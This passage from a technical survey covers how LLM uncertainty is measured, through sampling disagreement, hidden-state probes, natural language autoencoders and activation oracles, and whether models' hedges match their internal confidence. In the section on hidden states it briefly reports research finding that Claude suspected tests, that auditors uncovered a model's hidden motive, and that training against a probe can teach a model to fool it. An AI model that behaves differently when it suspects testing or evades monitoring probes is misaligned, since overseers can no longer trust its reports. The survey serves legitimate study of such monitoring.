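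Tan and colleagues then tested four detection methods on four models. For each model, they built one set of questions on which the model's errors were all consistent and another on which they all varied. Each set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The table gives the range of AUROC over the four models and both subjects.

| Method | Errors that vary | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
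| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe on the model's own hidden states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy detects consistent errors very poorly almost by definition, because these errors have an entropy of about zero. A correct answer can at best tie with them, and one that varies looks more uncertain. The other methods' drop in accuracy is more informative because they don't depend on repeated answers. Even the probe lost accuracy, which suggests that the model's hidden states also contain less evidence of these errors.

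The results are similar on TruthfulQA, a test that does not select errors for consistency. It asks about common misconceptions, which models tend to repeat with confidence. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), semantic entropy scored only 0.58 on this test, while probes scored 0.77 to 0.92.

For the last row of the table, a second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and a probe on its hidden states estimates whether the answer is wrong. The final score is a weighted average of the two models' probe estimates. This works because models often fail on different questions. Llama-3.1-70B made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. Much of the gain may come from the second model knowing more. When Qwen2.5-72B checked the answers of Qwen2.5-7B, the best weighting gave the smaller model's probe no weight. The combined score is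 then a useful warning, but it no longer describes the first model's internal uncertainty.

Agreement between two models doesn't prove an answer correct either. In Ding's data, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on ten of the 14 GPQA questions that both got wrong, about twice as many as chance would predict.

### Samples, temperature and grouping

A few samples can give a false impression of certainty. With the probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 from the example about Australia, three samples all agree 24% of the time. Ten samples almost never all agree, but the share that names Canberra still has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. An interface that displays "63%" after ten samples would overstate the precision of the estimate.

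More samples cost more. Pishehvar and colleagues worked out when it pays to use semantic entropy to decide which questions to pass from a small model to a large one. If the small model samples $k$ answers to every question and passes on a share $r$ of the questions, the scheme saves money only if

$$\gamma > \frac{k}{1-r}$$

where $\gamma$ is the cost of one answer from the large model divided by the cost of one from the small model. With ten samples and 30% of questions passed on, the large model has to be more than 14 times as expensive. Otherwise it is cheaper to ask the large model every time.

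Several methods reduce the computation needed to estimate disagreement. In a simulation on Ding's data, a rule that stopped sampling once the answers agreed needed about 20 samples instead of 50, without making more errors. In 2024 Kossen and colleagues trained probes that predict semantic entropy from a single run of the model. The survey by Lin and colleagues covers this method. Developers can also train a model to output its own agreement rate.

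Entropy, like the agreement rate, depends on the temperature. If one token decides between the three cities, the formula for token probabilities gives an entropy of 0.59 nats at a temperature of 0.5, 0.90 at 1 and 1.04 at 2. Farquhar and colleagues found that their method was not very sensitive to the sampling settings. This is plausible for AUROC, which depends only on how the answers rank. A percentage on a user's screen would still change with the temperature, because it shows the value itself.

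The grouping step also makes mistakes. A model that was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The software put these in separate groups and raised a false alarm. The contradiction test used for the faithfulness score would avoid this error, but it could also hide real differences in detail.

Answers to multiple-choice questions are easy to group, but a model may choose an option for its position in the list rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer in every order for only 35% of them. The LSAT study found no such effect in the leading models it tested, so the problem may mainly affect weaker models or harder questions.

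### Turning disagreement into text

The simplest display is a percentage, but agreement among answers can be much higher than accuracy. In Ding's GPQA runs, GPT-4.1's samples agreed 89% of the time on average, yet the majority answer was right only 48% of the time. A display could truthfully say "nine out of ten attempts gave this answer", but "90% likely to be correct" would be badly wrong. Agreement and accuracy are closer on easier questions. GPT-4o's self-consistency, for example, had a calibration error of only 0.03 on school maths. A developer who wants to display the chance that an answer is right therefore has to check agreement rates against marked answers to the same kind of question.

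A percentage also doesn't show what the alternative answers were. *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) proposes naming them in a sentence, for example that France's main city has a 75% chance of being Paris but could also be Toulouse or Marseille. Interfaces such as RELIC instead let readers compare the sampled answers themselves.

To test whether such a summary sentence matches a model's answers, Kirchhof and colleagues hide a word in a fresh answer and ask another model to guess it, once given the summary and once given 50 sampled answers. If the summary contains the same information as the samples, the two sets of predictions should be nearly identical. Across all comparisons, this measure agreed with the majority of human raters almost as well as the raters agreed with one another.

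When a prompt asked models to summarise all the answers they considered possible, their summaries were usually no closer to their sampled answers than a single plain answer was. Reasoning models did no better, and one large model often listed alternatives that it never gave when sampled. When the software first sampled 20 answers and then had the same model summarise them, the summary was closer to the sampled answers than the plain answer was for 15 of 16 models. The average time per question rose from 1.6 seconds to 3.7 seconds with ten samples and 4.5 seconds with 20.

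The summaries of sampled answers also contained the correct answer more often than plain answers did (76% vs. 71%). A text that lists several answers has more chances to include the right one, so the higher rate does not show that readers would pick it out.

The pattern of disagreement can also suggest why a model is unsure. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* gives the example of who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. Some answers named Robert Borden and noted that he served until July, while others named Arthur Meighen and noted that he took office that month. Both sets of answers had the facts right, but the question was ambiguous. In another example, half of the answers about a flashlight were based on the mistaken assumption that a battery stores electrical energy rather than chemical energy, which suggests missing knowledge.

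To automate the diagnosis, the researchers sampled ten answers per question and kept the questions whose answers had high entropy. They gave each question and its ten answers to a second model, OpenAI's o1-mini, and attributed the answers to a fictional person called Tom. The model labelled the cause of the disagreement as an ambiguous question, a gap in knowledge or both. When it identified a gap in knowledge, the researchers prompted it again to name the missing fact or concept.

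The labels had some validity. Clarifying a set of ambiguous questions reduced Llama-3-8B's entropy by 37% where the label was ambiguity and by 24% where it was missing knowledge. Accurate labels should produce a wider gap, since clarifying a question should do little for a model that lacks the facts. The study had no correct labels to compare with, so it does not show how often a given label is right.

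In a separate test on physics questions, the researchers searched the web for the concept the second model had named and added a short passage about it to the prompt. GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it had been unsure about rose from 30% to 72%, and Llama-3-8B's rose from 28% to 35%. A relevant passage could help even if the diagnosis was only roughly right. Still, a note that the answers disagree about what a battery stores is more useful than a bare percentage, because it gives the user something to look up.

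## Measurements on models: probes of hidden states

Probes detected many of the consistent errors that Tan and colleagues could not find by comparing repeated answers. But only the company that runs a closed commercial model can use a probe on it, because nobody else has the hidden states.

### Building a correctness probe

A developer has the model answer a few hundred questions or more with known answers, and marks each response right or wrong. For each response, the software saves a hidden state $h$ from a chosen layer and token. The simplest probe is a logistic regression. It multiplies each number in $h$ by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

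$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top h + b)}}$$

Here $w$ holds the weights and $b$ is a constant. A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a sum of 1.1 gives 0.75. With $y = 1$ for a right answer and $y = 0$ for a wrong one, training looks for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$-\sum_i \bigl[\, y_i \ln \hat{p}_i + (1 - y_i)\ln(1 - \hat{p}_i) \,\bigr]$$

usually with a penalty on large weights. A hidden state has thousands of numbers, and without the penalty the probe could simply memorise the training answers.

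The test set must contain only questions that are absent from the training set. If answers to the same question appear in both sets, the probe can score well by recognising the question. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, reports that this mistake inflated the results of an earlier paper on the same model.

The labels used to train a probe can also be wrong. In one of Kirin's tests on school maths, 61% of answers counted as correct when the model was limited to 224 tokens. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94% of the answers that the software could read were correct. Many of the "wrong" answers were unfinished, so a probe trained on those labels would partly have learned to predict which solutions run long.

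A probe output of 0.75 means that about three in four answers with similar hidden states were right, if the probe is well calibrated and the new questions resemble the old ones. The probe makes this estimate from outside the model. A working probe shows that the hidden states contain information about whether an answer is right, but not that the model uses it.

### Predicting correctness before the answer

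Kirin tested whether a probe can predict an error before the model answers. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times for every token. In each logic puzzle, it had to decide from a list of facts and rules whether a statement was true, false or unknown.

At first the probe used the reasoning up to the line marked "FINAL ANSWER". But 56% of the responses in one set had already stated the correct conclusion by then, so the probe may have been checking an answer rather than predicting one. Kirin therefore ran a new test with only the first 48 tokens of reasoning and left out responses that had already stated an answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities. Only 45 of the 412 test answers were wrong, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

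Much of this could reflect question difficulty. Prompt length and the number of proof steps alone gave an AUROC of 0.686. On 1,164 new and harder puzzles, token probabilities and six facts about the question scored 0.681, the hidden states 0.683, and everything together 0.734. The gain from adding the hidden states was too small to distinguish clearly from zero. This was a demanding comparison because one of the six facts was which option was correct, which no deployed system would know.

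A cleaner control compares a right and a wrong answer to the same question, which holds difficulty constant. The probe gave the right answer the higher score in 74% of 73 such pairs, while the token probabilities and question facts did so in 52%. So the probe detected something besides difficulty. But a simple classifier given only the words of the prompt and the same 48 tokens picked the right answer in 75% of the pairs, so that information was also in the visible text. The probe did well mainly when the wrong answer came sooner than the right one, which would fit a model that concludes too early. The same test gave 53% on school maths and 57% on a related model, neither clearly better than chance.

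For a warning shown early in the reasoning, then, a developer without access to hidden states might do just as well with a classifier that reads the text. Once four answers to each question were complete, the early probe added no measurable information beyond their agreement, length and token probabilities. A later probe, which read the reasoning up to the final-answer line, was more useful. When Kirin kept the 70% of answers that scored highest on this probe, 92.6% of them were right, compared with 88.4% when Kirin ranked answers by length and token probabilities.

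### Wording and length as rival explanations

The wording of a question can account for much of what a probe finds before the model has written anything. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, trained probes on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, using five Qwen2.5 models and six sets of questions. Each probe had to predict whether ten sampled answers to a question would vary more than usual for that model and question set, not whether the answers would be correct.

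For each of 24 combinations of model and question set, the researchers found the earliest layer at which the probe was informative. In 12 of them, including 9 of the 11 with factual questions, the probe at that layer did no better than a classifier that saw only the words of the question. Probes at deeper layers did better, and on factual questions their best AUROC was 0.04 to 0.13 higher than the word classifier's. That margin somewhat overstates the probes' advantage, because the researchers kept only combinations in which the probe beat the word classifier at some layer.

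Two further controls catch mistakes in the set-up. A probe should do no better than chance when its labels are shuffled, or when it is applied to the last prompt token before the first layer, where the token's vector cannot yet contain anything about the question. One combination failed the second check with an AUROC of 0.634, and the researchers dropped it. An earlier version of their software had kept recording while the model wrote its answer, which let the output leak into the probe's input.

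Length confounds methods that use the whole response, because wrong answers tend to be longer. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for three reasoning models on four sets of questions. They sorted responses into ten groups by length, computed the AUROC within each group and averaged the results.

| Method | Ordinary AUROC | AUROC among responses of similar length |
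|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average entropy of the next token | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Feature-Gaps, a direction fitted to labelled examples | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| U-Lens, the method from *U-Space* | 0.71 | 0.69 |

Counting tokens did about as well as most of the other methods. Length is a good warning sign if long answers are wrong more often, but measuring it doesn't require hidden states.

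### Mapping doubt token by token

The U-Lens does not learn from right and wrong answers. It starts from words that express doubt or certainty and looks for matching directions in the hidden states:

1. Braun and colleagues sort the words into four kinds of uncertainty: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general doubt.
2. A tool called the Jacobian lens finds a direction for each word. It estimates how a small change in a middle layer would affect the final layer, and from that which change would make the word more likely.
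3. For each kind of uncertainty, the researchers subtract the average direction for certainty from the average direction for doubt, then adjust the four results so that they are at right angles.
4. The software measures how well each token's hidden state lines up with the four directions.

The method scores a response by multiplying the alignment at the marker that ends the reasoning by the average next-token entropy. Including the alignment raised the length-controlled AUROC by 0.02 on two models and 0.06 on the third, compared with entropy alone.

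The measurements at every token also show where each kind of uncertainty appears in the text. When asked whether Hamlet was left-handed and whether he loved Ophelia, Qwen3.5 replied that Shakespeare never specifies Hamlet's handedness and that Hamlet did love her, though he cruelly rejected her. The resulting map marked "specifies" as missing information, "love" as conflicting evidence and the final "her" as general doubt.

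The first two labels make sense, but it is hard to see what is doubtful about "her". The map shows each kind of uncertainty as a share of the total, and the shares always add up to 100%, so even a token with no uncertainty gets a label. Adding one of the directions to the hidden states made models hesitate on easy questions, so the directions do affect behaviour. But the published accuracy figures are for the single score, not for the labels on individual words.

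A better lens might improve the map. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present an early version of such a lens in *Circuits Updates*. It discards noisy data and can directly replace the original lens.

### Locating the faulty step

A warning at the step where the reasoning went wrong would be more useful to users than a general one. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes could locate that step, using two Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard maths problems.

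To find the faulty step in a wrong solution, they cut the solution into steps of at least 400 tokens, had the model continue from many points, usually 8 or 16 times from each, and counted how often it still reached the right answer. They defined the faulty step as the one after which the success rate never again rises above 10%. For example, if a solution introduces a sign error and everything afterwards builds on it, the faulty step is the one with the sign error. Some wrong solutions have no such step, because the problem was out of reach from the start or because the model could have recovered right up to the end.

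A probe trained on final answers detected wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked or retraced its work, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The hidden states helped, but by less than the 0.05 the researchers had set in advance as a meaningful gain.

The probe also missed most of the solutions with a faulty step. For the larger model, it rated 81% of them as more likely right than wrong, compared with 47% of the failed solutions that were still recoverable at the end. A stricter cut-off would catch more errors but also flag more correct solutions. Users also can't rely on the score to decide whether to try again, because a second probe, trained differently on the same hidden states, ranked these two kinds of failure in the opposite order.

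Finding the faulty step was harder still. Faulty steps tend to come late, at a median of 70% of the way through for the smaller model, so the researchers compared their probes with a rule that always picks the same relative position. On 2,289 new solutions, a probe trained to find the step did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. An average of five such probes beat it with one of two training settings. The labels may partly explain these results, since they come from few continuations and only every second step. Still, none of the individual probes was accurate enough to use for choosing which passage to highlight.

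Continuing the solution from selected points works better. In a replay of saved data, a search that did this came within two steps of the fault in 80% of cases and needed about seven points per solution. The replay makes the search look better than it would in live use, because the same data had defined where the fault was, and a live system would have to generate several continuations at each point.

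### New subjects

A probe can fail on a new subject by giving miscalibrated probabilities while still ranking answers well, or by ranking them badly. If every hidden state in the new subject shifts by the same vector $d$, every sum in the logistic formula changes by the same amount, $w^\top d$. The ranking and the AUROC stay the same, and a developer can correct the probabilities by refitting $b$ on a small number of marked answers. If a different direction separates right from wrong answers in the new subject, refitting $b$ won't fix the ranking, and the probe needs new training data.

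There is some evidence that both calibration and ranking can get worse outside the training setting. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict whether they could answer a question, and found that this skill partly carried over to new tasks but that calibration suffered. Kirin found that a probe trained to rank finished answers from public datasets worked almost as well on closely related models. But when the probe had to pick out the correct answers among the model's own samples, its AUROC was only 0.35 to 0.48. That test had 16 questions and changed the task rather than the subject, but the scores shown to a user would have ranked answers no better than chance.

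The U-Lens needs no marked answers, so it depends less on any one subject. Braun and colleagues report that it carries over to new subjects more reliably than methods trained on labels. Anyone using a probe on a new subject should still mark some answers there and check AUROC and calibration separately.

### Translating hidden states into text

A probe gives a number for a question that someone chose in advance. Other tools turn hidden states into sentences. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic considers methods that inspect a model's internals more urgent than before because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

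*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced Anthropic's own tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA consists of two copies of the model under study. One turns a hidden state into a short text, and the other is trained to rebuild the hidden state from that text alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt state closely matches the original, but does not directly reward the text for being true or even readable.

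Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes how the company used the tool to check its models before release. The tool's texts indicated that Claude suspected a test on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations. In another exercise, automated auditors found a model's hidden motive 12–15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% of the time without it. Anthropic does not describe using the tool to measure how sure Claude is of an answer. The U-Lens comes closer to measuring this, since its directions come from words about doubt.

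NLA texts can also be wrong. One quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a conversation that did not contain it. Users can catch a made-up quotation by rereading the conversation, but they have no such check for a made-up claim about the model's doubts. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many texts and tries to confirm them by other means. Describing each hidden state also takes hundreds of tokens, which is too much computation to repeat for every word of a long answer.

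The training goal has a deeper problem, which is that a text can identify a hidden state without describing it well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment in which a similar tool's texts could be used to pick the right hidden state from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple probes were better at classifying the same states. It also cites evidence that the NLAs released for open models mostly summarise their input, and a summary of the question gives a user no information about whether the answer is right. The first stage of training may contribute to this summarising, since it uses Claude-written summaries of the preceding text, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026).

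Activation oracles, introduced in *Activation Oracles* (2025), answer questions about a hidden state, so somebody could ask one directly whether the model is unsure. But as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out, an oracle may reconstruct the nearby text from the hidden state and answer from that. It could then report doubt because the question looks hard, the same problem that the word classifier revealed in probes. Oracles can also have blind spots for particular concepts after further training (*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, 2026).

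An oracle's own confidence is unreliable as well. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, had four oracles name a secret word that another model had learned to hint at but never say. The oracles were right in 17% to 65% of cases, and their stated confidence was useless. In one pair of examples, an oracle stated 100% confidence in both a right and a wrong answer, although agreement over twenty samples was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. An oracle that reported a model's doubt would therefore need an uncertainty estimate of its own.

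*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether NLA texts reveal facts that a model cannot or will not state, such as the native language of an essay's author. Researchers could test for uncertainty in the same way, by checking whether the texts mention doubt more often when the model's sampled answers disagree.

### What a user could see

The simplest option is to show users the probe's probability. This keeps the ranking and the degree of doubt but gives no reason for the doubt. Calibration error is again a poor guide to which number to show. On 842 questions, Ghosh and colleagues measured an error of 0.037 for stated confidence after correction, 0.050 for probes and 0.070 for agreement among answers. Stated confidence had the lowest error because it stayed near the average accuracy. It also had the lowest resolution, which measures how much accuracy differs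 between low and high scores, at 0.032, compared with 0.052 for probes and 0.064 for agreement.

Highlighting shows readers where to look, but the software must reduce a continuous score to a yes or no for each passage, so readers cannot tell slight doubt from serious doubt. They may also assume that the error is in the highlighted passage, which the study of faulty steps gives little reason to believe. Even if the error is there, a 400-token step is a long paragraph to search.

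An explanation can include the probe's estimate as a test result, for example "In tests, about three in four answers with a score like this were right." This keeps the probability and shows where it comes from. "I'm fairly sure" is shorter, but it drops the number and presents an outside estimate as the model's own judgment. An NLA or an oracle could write something more specific, but it might invent the reason. Developers can also train the model to state the probe's estimate, but training against a probe can teach the model to fool it.

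## Tests of whether a model's wording matches its internal uncertainty

Developers who have an estimate of a model's uncertainty can then check whether the model's wording matches it. Yona, Aharoni and Geva ran the first systematic test of this in 2024, using their faithfulness score. They tested two GPT models and three Gemini models on factual questions from PopQA, which covers many obscure subjects, and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

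### Models seldom hedge unless asked

With an ordinary prompt, none of the five models hedged. They scored between 0.52 and 0.57, close to the 0.5 that a model gets for stating every answer without hedging. Yet the models were far from certain of every answer. On PopQA, the highest average confidence of any model was only about 0.8.

Asking the models to hedge when unsure helped a little. Gemini Ultra did best, with 0.70 on PopQA, but its score fell to 0.53 when the prompt also contained four worked examples. GPT-4 reached 0.63 with the examples. The models often hedged answers they gave consistently and stated inconsistent ones without hedging. Asking them for less specific answers when unsure, such as a decade instead of a year, made no difference.

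*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 16 models and ten sets of questions, including maths, science and common sense. Without instructions, the models averaged 0.36 to 0.54. The researchers then tried four short requests to express doubt, and no wording was best for every model. With the best prompt for each model and dataset, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62. These figures are somewhat higher than a user should expect, because a user would not know in advance which prompt to pick.

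Some of the lowest scores look like artefacts. If each answer makes one claim and the model's confidence covers the whole range from 0 to 1, even the worst possible wording would score 0.25. That wording would express certainty whenever confidence is below 0.5 and complete doubt whenever it is above. But Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.00 on HaluEval, a set of questions about hallucinations, probably because their confidence covered only part of the range and the software counted the empty part as zero. Gani and colleagues also describe this weakness of the score.

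The same problem may affect *MetaFaith*'s finding that methods for matching a model's confidence to its accuracy make its wording less faithful. Two of these methods scored 0.10 to 0.29, mostly below the supposed minimum, so their scores are weak evidence of harm. A third method, which adjusts the temperature, raised faithfulness in some cases and lowered it in others.

### Prompts modelled on human self-monitoring

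Liu and colleagues also tried prompts based on *metacognition*, people's ability to monitor their own thinking. One kind has the model write reflections on its confidence before it answers. Another describes the model as very good at sensing its own uncertainty. The most successful kind combines that description with examples of hedges. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each wrote ten versions of every kind.

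The researchers tested which part of the best prompt mattered by removing the description and keeping the hedges. The table shows the faithfulness scores on PopQA, with a range where results differed between the two prompt-writing models.

| Model | Plain request to hedge | Examples of hedges only | Self-monitoring and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
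| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |

Between half and three-quarters of the gain remained without any mention of self-monitoring, so much of it seems to come from giving the model a richer set of phrases. Human raters preferred the responses over those from a plain request 83% of the time, and accuracy hardly changed.

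The prompt, as Gani and colleagues print it, assigns values to 17 phrases, such as 0.51 for "about even" and 0.13 for "little chance". They use a judging model to rate how decisive a text sounds, and its instructions include examples that give the same two phrases values of 0.506 and 0.129. Both sets of values appear to come from one survey of human readers, so using them is reasonable, but the prompt shows the model being scored much of the scale the judge uses.

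A model can also reach 0.75 by attaching the same hedge to every answer, so the higher scores alone don't show that the models now hedge the answers they are uncertain about.

### Letting each model define its own hedges

These scores depend on how people read a phrase. A model might write "perhaps" whenever its confidence is about 90%, and a user who learned this could still rely on the word. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tests this possibility on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using 11 datasets.

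The study gives each phrase $E$ a value, the model's average internal confidence in the $S$ sentences where it used that phrase:

$$\mathrm{MIC}(E) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s\,:\,E \in s} \mathrm{conf}_M(s)$$

If a model writes "perhaps" in three sentences and its confidence in them is 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, the value of "perhaps" is 0.9. The researchers compute a separate value for each dataset, ignore rare phrases and count the absence of a hedge as its own phrase. They then use seven measures to check whether the values are stable and informative.

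| Measure | What it checks | Range over the 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| Error within a dataset | How far a phrase's value is from the model's confidence on new questions from the same dataset | 0.08–0.16 |
| Error across datasets | The same, but with a value taken from a different dataset | 0.12–0.29 |
| Variation of one phrase | How much a phrase's value changes between datasets | 0.11–0.40 |
| Spread between phrases | How much the values of different phrases differ within a dataset | 0.08–0.29 |
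| Ranking | Whether phrases keep the same order from one dataset to another | 0.32–0.90 |
| Link to accuracy | Whether phrases have higher values on datasets where the model is more accurate | 0.07–0.70 |
| Link to faithfulness | Whether phrases have higher values on datasets where the wording is more faithful as people read it | −0.66 to 0.68 |

The two rows on variation and spread give the standard deviation divided by the mean, and the last three rows are correlations.

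The values transferred poorly to new subjects, with a larger error across datasets than within one for every model. For GPT-5, the error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. In seven models, the values also rose with accuracy (a correlation above 0.6), so the same hedge tended to stand for less confidence on harder datasets. A user who learned what "probably" means in a model's history answers would misread it in the same model's maths answers.

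Different phrases also had similar values. With an average value of 0.8, a spread of 0.2 means that the phrases typically lie only 0.16 from the average. Stability doesn't help if the phrases all mean nearly the same thing. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the most stable models, but its spread was only 0.08. Larger models were generally more stable than smaller ones, but they didn't distinguish better between phrases.

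The ranking looks more encouraging, with a correlation of at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models, though most of that correlation came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When the researchers left out sentences without a hedge, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. For Qwen3-1.7B, it rose slightly, from 0.77 to 0.78.

Even if hedges always ranked in the same order, they would not tell a user how much to trust an answer. Suppose "possibly", "probably" and no hedge stand for confidence of 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80 on trivia but 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40 on law. The order is the same for both topics, but an unhedged answer about law deserves less trust than a "possibly" about trivia.

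The study also tested a self-monitoring prompt on four models. The spread between phrases shrank in all of them, falling from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama-3.1-8B. This adds to the suspicion that such prompts raise the faithfulness score partly by making models hedge more, without making the hedges more informative.

### Doubt in long reasoning texts

A reasoning model can express and withdraw doubt many times before it answers. Gani and colleagues therefore score each step of its reasoning text, or *trace*, separately:

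1. The software splits the trace at blank lines, and a judging model rates how decisive each step sounds.
2. The researchers estimate the model's confidence in the step from token probabilities, hidden states and resampling. For resampling, the software keeps everything before the step, generates ten continuations of up to 200 tokens and counts how many agree with the original step. It does this for at most 20 steps per trace to limit the cost.
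3. Each step gets a faithfulness score, and the trace's score is the average over its steps.

The overall score for a dataset covers only the range of confidence found in the traces. This avoids empty ranges, but the scores can't be compared with the earlier ones, and a model that never hedges no longer gets 0.5. Qwen2.5-7B, which is not a reasoning model, scored 0.91 on competition maths by the hidden-state estimate. Its average decisiveness was 0.97 and its average confidence was 0.94, so it scored well by sounding sure nearly all the time.

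The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1-8B and QwQ-32B averaged between 0.66 and 0.78, depending on the estimate. Their traces more often sounded too doubtful than too sure. By the hidden-state estimate, confidence exceeded decisiveness in 65% of cases and fell short of it in 27%. Resampling showed almost no difference between the two. The token-probability estimate divides a score with no upper limit by 8 and caps the result at 1, so a different divisor would have shifted the balance between too doubtful and too sure.

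Self-monitoring prompts did not make the traces more faithful. The average change was about zero for all three estimates, even though the prompts improved some answers. DeepSeek-R1-8B's accuracy on competition maths, for example, rose from 63% to 77%.

These scores cover only the trace, so they don't show whether doubt expressed there also appears in the final answer. In one published example, QwQ-32B had to decide whether a sentence overruled an earlier legal decision. The trace described the judgment as speculative because details of the earlier case were missing, but the final answer gave a legal explanation without expressing that doubt and concluded "No". The answer was correct, so leaving out the doubt did no harm in this case.

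Many users see only a summary of the trace, and summarizing can also remove hedges. Gani and colleagues did not test summaries. One direct test would be to rate how decisively the trace, the summary and the final answer state the same claim.

### Hedging by role and subject

A model may also hedge because the situation seems to call for it. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson et al., 2025) tested six commercial models, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on the same 250 trivia questions in different roles. The roles included an employee trying to impress a boss and a suspect trying to convince an interrogator.

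In the neutral setting, most models expressed confidence only in words, only in numbers, or not at all. When playing a citizen addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed it, often in both forms. This resembles human politeness, since people also hedge more when they speak to someone of higher status. The questions were the same in every role, so what the models knew probably doesn't explain the whole change.

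The match between expressed confidence and accuracy also changed with the role. The calibration error of numerical confidence was as high as 0.44 in some settings. For verbal confidence, Ulmer and colleagues used a measure that is 1 when strong phrases such as "I'm certain" appear only with right answers and weak ones only with wrong answers, and −1 when the pattern is reversed. Scores ranged from below 0 to 1. Differences between academic subjects were similarly large.

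Some of this probably reflects writing conventions. In the text collections the researchers examined, "100%" was especially common in newspaper articles, and "50%" was more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers. Phrases that were common in these collections also tended to be common in the models' answers (rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.53), though nobody outside the companies knows whether the models trained on these texts. The experiments also compared wording with correctness rather than with resampled answers, so they are indirect evidence about faithfulness.

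### How people and models read the same phrase

People disagree about what hedges mean. In the psychological studies that Ulmer and colleagues review, people took "possible" to mean a probability anywhere from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also take the word to mean a higher probability when it describes a risk of deafness than when it describes an equally common risk of insomnia.

*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected human ratings of how much confidence 115 phrases express, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. It first used these ratings to turn models' hedges into confidence scores. On science questions, GPT-4o's hedges separated right from wrong answers better than semantic entropy did, by 5.6 percentage points of AUROC. On the school maths set GSM8K, the hedges did worse than chance.

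The researchers then replaced the human values with ones fitted to each model. They chose the values that best predict which of the model's answers are right, while keeping the values for phrases with similar meanings close together. With these values, a single response predicted errors about as well as methods that compare several samples.

Models often used words like "possible" with much less uncertainty than people read into them, so a user who takes such a word at its usual meaning would doubt the model too much. But Duan and colleagues fitted the values to correctness, so the values show how reliable an answer with a given phrase is, not how uncertain the model was internally. Values fitted on one subject may also mislead on another, because a phrase's value changed a lot between datasets in the study of models' own hedges.

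### Does the judging model read hedges as people do?

The judge's reading of a hedge affects the faithfulness score as much as the model's choice of words does. When Liu and colleagues compared judges with human ratings of short answers, the correlation was only 0.21 with the original 2024 instructions and 0.67 with their own. Gani and colleagues used a newer judge and got 0.88 for short answers but 0.63 for longer texts. The 0.88 may be too high, because the judge's instructions seem to contain values from the survey used to check it. The figure for longer texts is more relevant to reasoning traces.

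Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) built a larger test in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* They had four models write sentences with different degrees of confidence and collected five human ratings for each of 10,000 sentences. GPT-5, using the 2024 instructions, was typically off by about 17 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Simpler instructions reduced its error to about 14 points, and a small model trained for the task was off by about 7.

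An error of 17 points is about as large as the gains from self-monitoring prompts. Random errors mostly cancel out over many answers, but a judge that consistently misrates a common phrase would shift the whole result. Real readers also vary more than this test suggests. Tao and colleagues discarded ratings more than one standard deviation from the average for the intended level of confidence, and kept only the 1,622 sentences with at least three ratings left.

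### Is resampling the right measure of internal uncertainty?

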